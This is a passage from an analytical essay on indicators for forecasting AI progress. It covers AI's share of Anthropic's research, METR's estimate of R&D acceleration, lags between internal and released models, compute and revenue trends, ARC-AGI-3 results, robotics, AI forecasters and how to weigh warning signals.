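| Lead of internal models over released ones | The delay before release, often months | Rarely |
| Planned computing power and revenue | One to several years | Mostly |
| Tests on which AI scores low | Unknown, since scores can stay flat and then jump | Yes |
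| Agents' improvement with experience | Months, if anyone measured it regularly | Customers could |
| Range of physical tasks one system can do | Perhaps a year or more | Partly, through demonstrations |

### How much of the research AI does

Faster research would bring the next transition forward, whatever kind of system it involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things to track: how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Both figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

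If Claude did its 26% share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, which is a 35% gain in speed rather than 26%. The gain would be smaller if Claude led mostly minor work, and larger if it also helped with the work that people led.

Two readings are too few to fix a trend. If the February share was 1%, a straight line reaches 50% around February 2027, while a line in log-odds reaches it in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

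METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index:

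| Models and method | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index had already nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, so a further 1.9-fold increase would make the current pace about 3.5 times the pace before then. This estimate is rough because it combines two different indexes.

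METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

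Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

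Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, then

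speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour),

so a threefold speed-up in algorithms needs a ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra's range is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but this is only weak supporting evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to similar questions.

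The assessment also came late as a warning. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025 but published its estimate in November 2026. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR used figures in that version to calculate 1.97 for one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, citing the models it expected to build rather than those it already had.

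### Models the public can't use

Companies have better models than they release, which is part of the difficulty. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could see one step up at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models makes the acceleration much clearer, and raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. No one seems to regularly publish how many months released models lag behind internal ones.

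The gap can give useful warning because abilities usually exist before customers can use them, as they did before ChatGPT's release. But a wider gap doesn't always mean faster progress, because the gap also depends on when companies release their models. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and a company could close the gap by releasing its models sooner.

Companies can also run the same model with far more computing power than ordinary users have. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at something like 10,000 times. As with the Navier–Stokes problem, access to a model may therefore not be enough to predict what its developer can do with it.

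Secrecy doesn't explain all the surprise at METR's findings. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, although Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz thinks people should have taken the companies' warnings more seriously. This is fair, since Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, but outsiders still had to allow for the companies' interest in making their technology sound powerful.

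### Computing power and money

Data centres take a long time to build, so construction plans let forecasters look further ahead than a model's test scores do. Revenue gives a rough idea of what companies can afford. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, according to early figures, at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026.

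This apparent acceleration could come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

Planned spending can also be delayed. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a scorecard from an annual review of the field, lists as failed a 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. Revenue is also limited as a leading indicator because customers mostly pay for what models can already do.

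GPT-3 showed that even perfect information about computing power wouldn't identify the next kind of system. If METR is right, Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in compute. Investment is better evidence that rapid progress can continue than that a transition is close.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the loss of the signal

A test that current systems fail seems a natural place to look for the next jump in generality. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, where the player has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things. People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

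OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference was largest when the model had little time to reason, with scores of 17.5% and 98%. The score therefore depends on how the software handles memory as well as on the model, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both conditions.

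ARC Prize had also expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI to work out a game. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the better memory arrangements, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels.

The low scores had not indicated when this would happen. Much the same was true of scores on the first ARC-AGI test before o3. The models' reasoning was a little more informative. In the spring, ARC Prize had studied 160 attempts and found models that understood the effect of an action but not the game as a whole, or that formed a correct idea and then abandoned it. Counting such partial successes over time might have given some warning, much as the probability of a correct answer can rise in small models before their scores do.

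Astra could learn each game without further training, which is good evidence that adding some tasks now takes less work. It is weaker evidence of breadth, because all the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

Once models do well on a test, it becomes much less useful for measuring the next improvement. Stanford HAI (2026) observes that models now take only months to saturate tests that researchers meant to stay hard for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, rose from roughly 20% to the ceiling in fifteen months.

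Small errors matter a great deal when scores are near 100%. On a 100-question test, the difference between 98% and 99% is one question, which could be luck or a mistake in the answer key. In log-odds, that one question counts about as much as a rise from 2% to 4%.

METR's shortage of long tasks causes a similar problem. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. By March Cotra already thought this was much too conservative, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too imprecise to show whether the forecast had come true.

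Tests of research may stay useful for longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score, judged against the human researchers' choices, rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is closer to an independent researcher's work than reproducing a paper is, but only Anthropic can run this test on its sessions.

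### Learning from experience

Current agents can keep notes, but ordinary use doesn't normally change their weights. An agent that improved through practice in any job could take on new tasks without developers building training problems for each one. This ability would be a strong candidate for the next jump in generality.

The *State of AI Report* predicts that within a year an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, with no upgrade to the model. No established trend seems to exist for this kind of improvement. Of the report's 69 graded predictions since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The failures include a 2023 prediction that self-improving agents would far exceed previous results in a complex environment.

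A fair test would give the same new tasks to two copies of the agent, only one of which had the month's experience. The tasks would have to differ from the earlier work, or the experienced copy could look up old answers. If experience cut the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the researchers would need roughly 200 tasks per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If a month of experience halved a model's failure rate, that would equal about four months of ordinary progress, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so it would not be a large jump by itself. In METR's formula with β = 1, the odds of failing a task of length t are t/H, where H is the model's time horizon. Doubling H halves those odds, and time horizons have recently doubled about every four months.

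An agent that kept halving its failure rate in many unrelated jobs would be a much more significant result. Six halvings would reduce a 20% failure rate to 0.3%. To recognise such a change as a jump, researchers would have to start measuring agents in several occupations now. Otherwise they would have no earlier trend to compare the first impressive result with.

### The physical world

There are some trends in physical competence, but most measure a single job. Companies report how far their driverless cars travel, and the *State of AI Report* gives 2019 figures of 1.45 million miles for Waymo and 831,000 for Cruise. Greater mileage shows that a system can do that job more widely or reliably, but doesn't show that it can do other jobs.

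Investment in humanoid robots rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025, although the *State of AI Report* had predicted that it would trail off. The rise shows that investors are growing more confident, but they may be wrong about how soon the robots will be useful. The report also wrongly predicted that by 2023 DeepMind would train a model ten times larger than Gato, its system for games, conversation and robot control. Gato's range of tasks had made a larger version look like the obvious next step, but no public successor of that size appeared in time.

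Demonstration videos are even less reliable. If a robot folds a shirt in 30% of attempts, a company that films ten attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one good video. A useful measurement would include every attempt, in homes where the robot wasn't trained.

A jump in physical generality would require one trained system to handle unrelated chores, such as laundry, cooking and simple repairs, at a useful speed and without new demonstrations. To foresee such a jump, it would help to track over time how many kinds of chore a system can do and how many demonstrations it needs to learn another. Neither measure seems to exist in a standard form that covers different manufacturers.

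### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might also help to interpret these indicators. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, citing the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench, a regular comparison of human and AI forecasters. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Metaculus's summer results are also consistent with rough equality between human and AI forecasters.

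Using an indicator requires a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a transition within a year if AI comes to lead half of Anthropic's research. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that these systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

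Policymakers often need a causal forecast, which is harder still. AI research might speed up after a company gives its agents more work, but both could result from a better model. A forecaster can try to separate the causes by considering every combination of relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which an AI system can work through much more cheaply than a person. Researchers can't rerun the history of AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing the results in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what happens.

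Both people and machines have been especially bad at forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, shortly before the Navier–Stokes solution, the top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do sometimes happen, but forecasters had been underestimating AI progress for years. Some experts Alexander consulted still doubt that AI is a special case.

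A good overall record can hide this weakness. Suppose a forecasting system has an average Brier score of 0.10 on 99 ordinary questions and gives a 5% chance to one transition that then happens. Its average rises only to 0.108. Ordinary questions also tend to have many past cases to learn from, while a change in the kind of leading AI system has few.

### When an alarm should count

These indicators could help someone planning regulations or safety tests estimate how soon a development might arrive, even if they don't show which new abilities it would bring. If AI has doubled the pace of research, a development that would have taken 24 months at the old rate might take 12. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, in which case it would take about 18 or 8 months.

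The difficulty is deciding how much a particular reading should change a forecast. Suppose the chance of a transition in the next year is 20%, and an indicator gives an alarm before 80% of transitions but also in 30% of years without one. After an alarm, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%.

That would justify more preparation, but a transition would still be less likely than not. The real alarm rates are unknown because so few transitions have occurred. Watching many indicators also increases the number of false alarms. If ten independent indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 65%. The same models and staff affect all of Anthropic's internal measures, so agreement among them is less informative than agreement among independent measures.

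A company can also influence whether a warning threshold is treated as crossed. If its safety policy attaches consequences to a twofold speed-up, it has a reason to describe an estimate of 1.97 as below the threshold. Publishing the estimate and its range at fixed intervals would make that harder. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and to have them monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads. This could give the public earlier and more trustworthy measurements if the evaluators can publish enough of the evidence.
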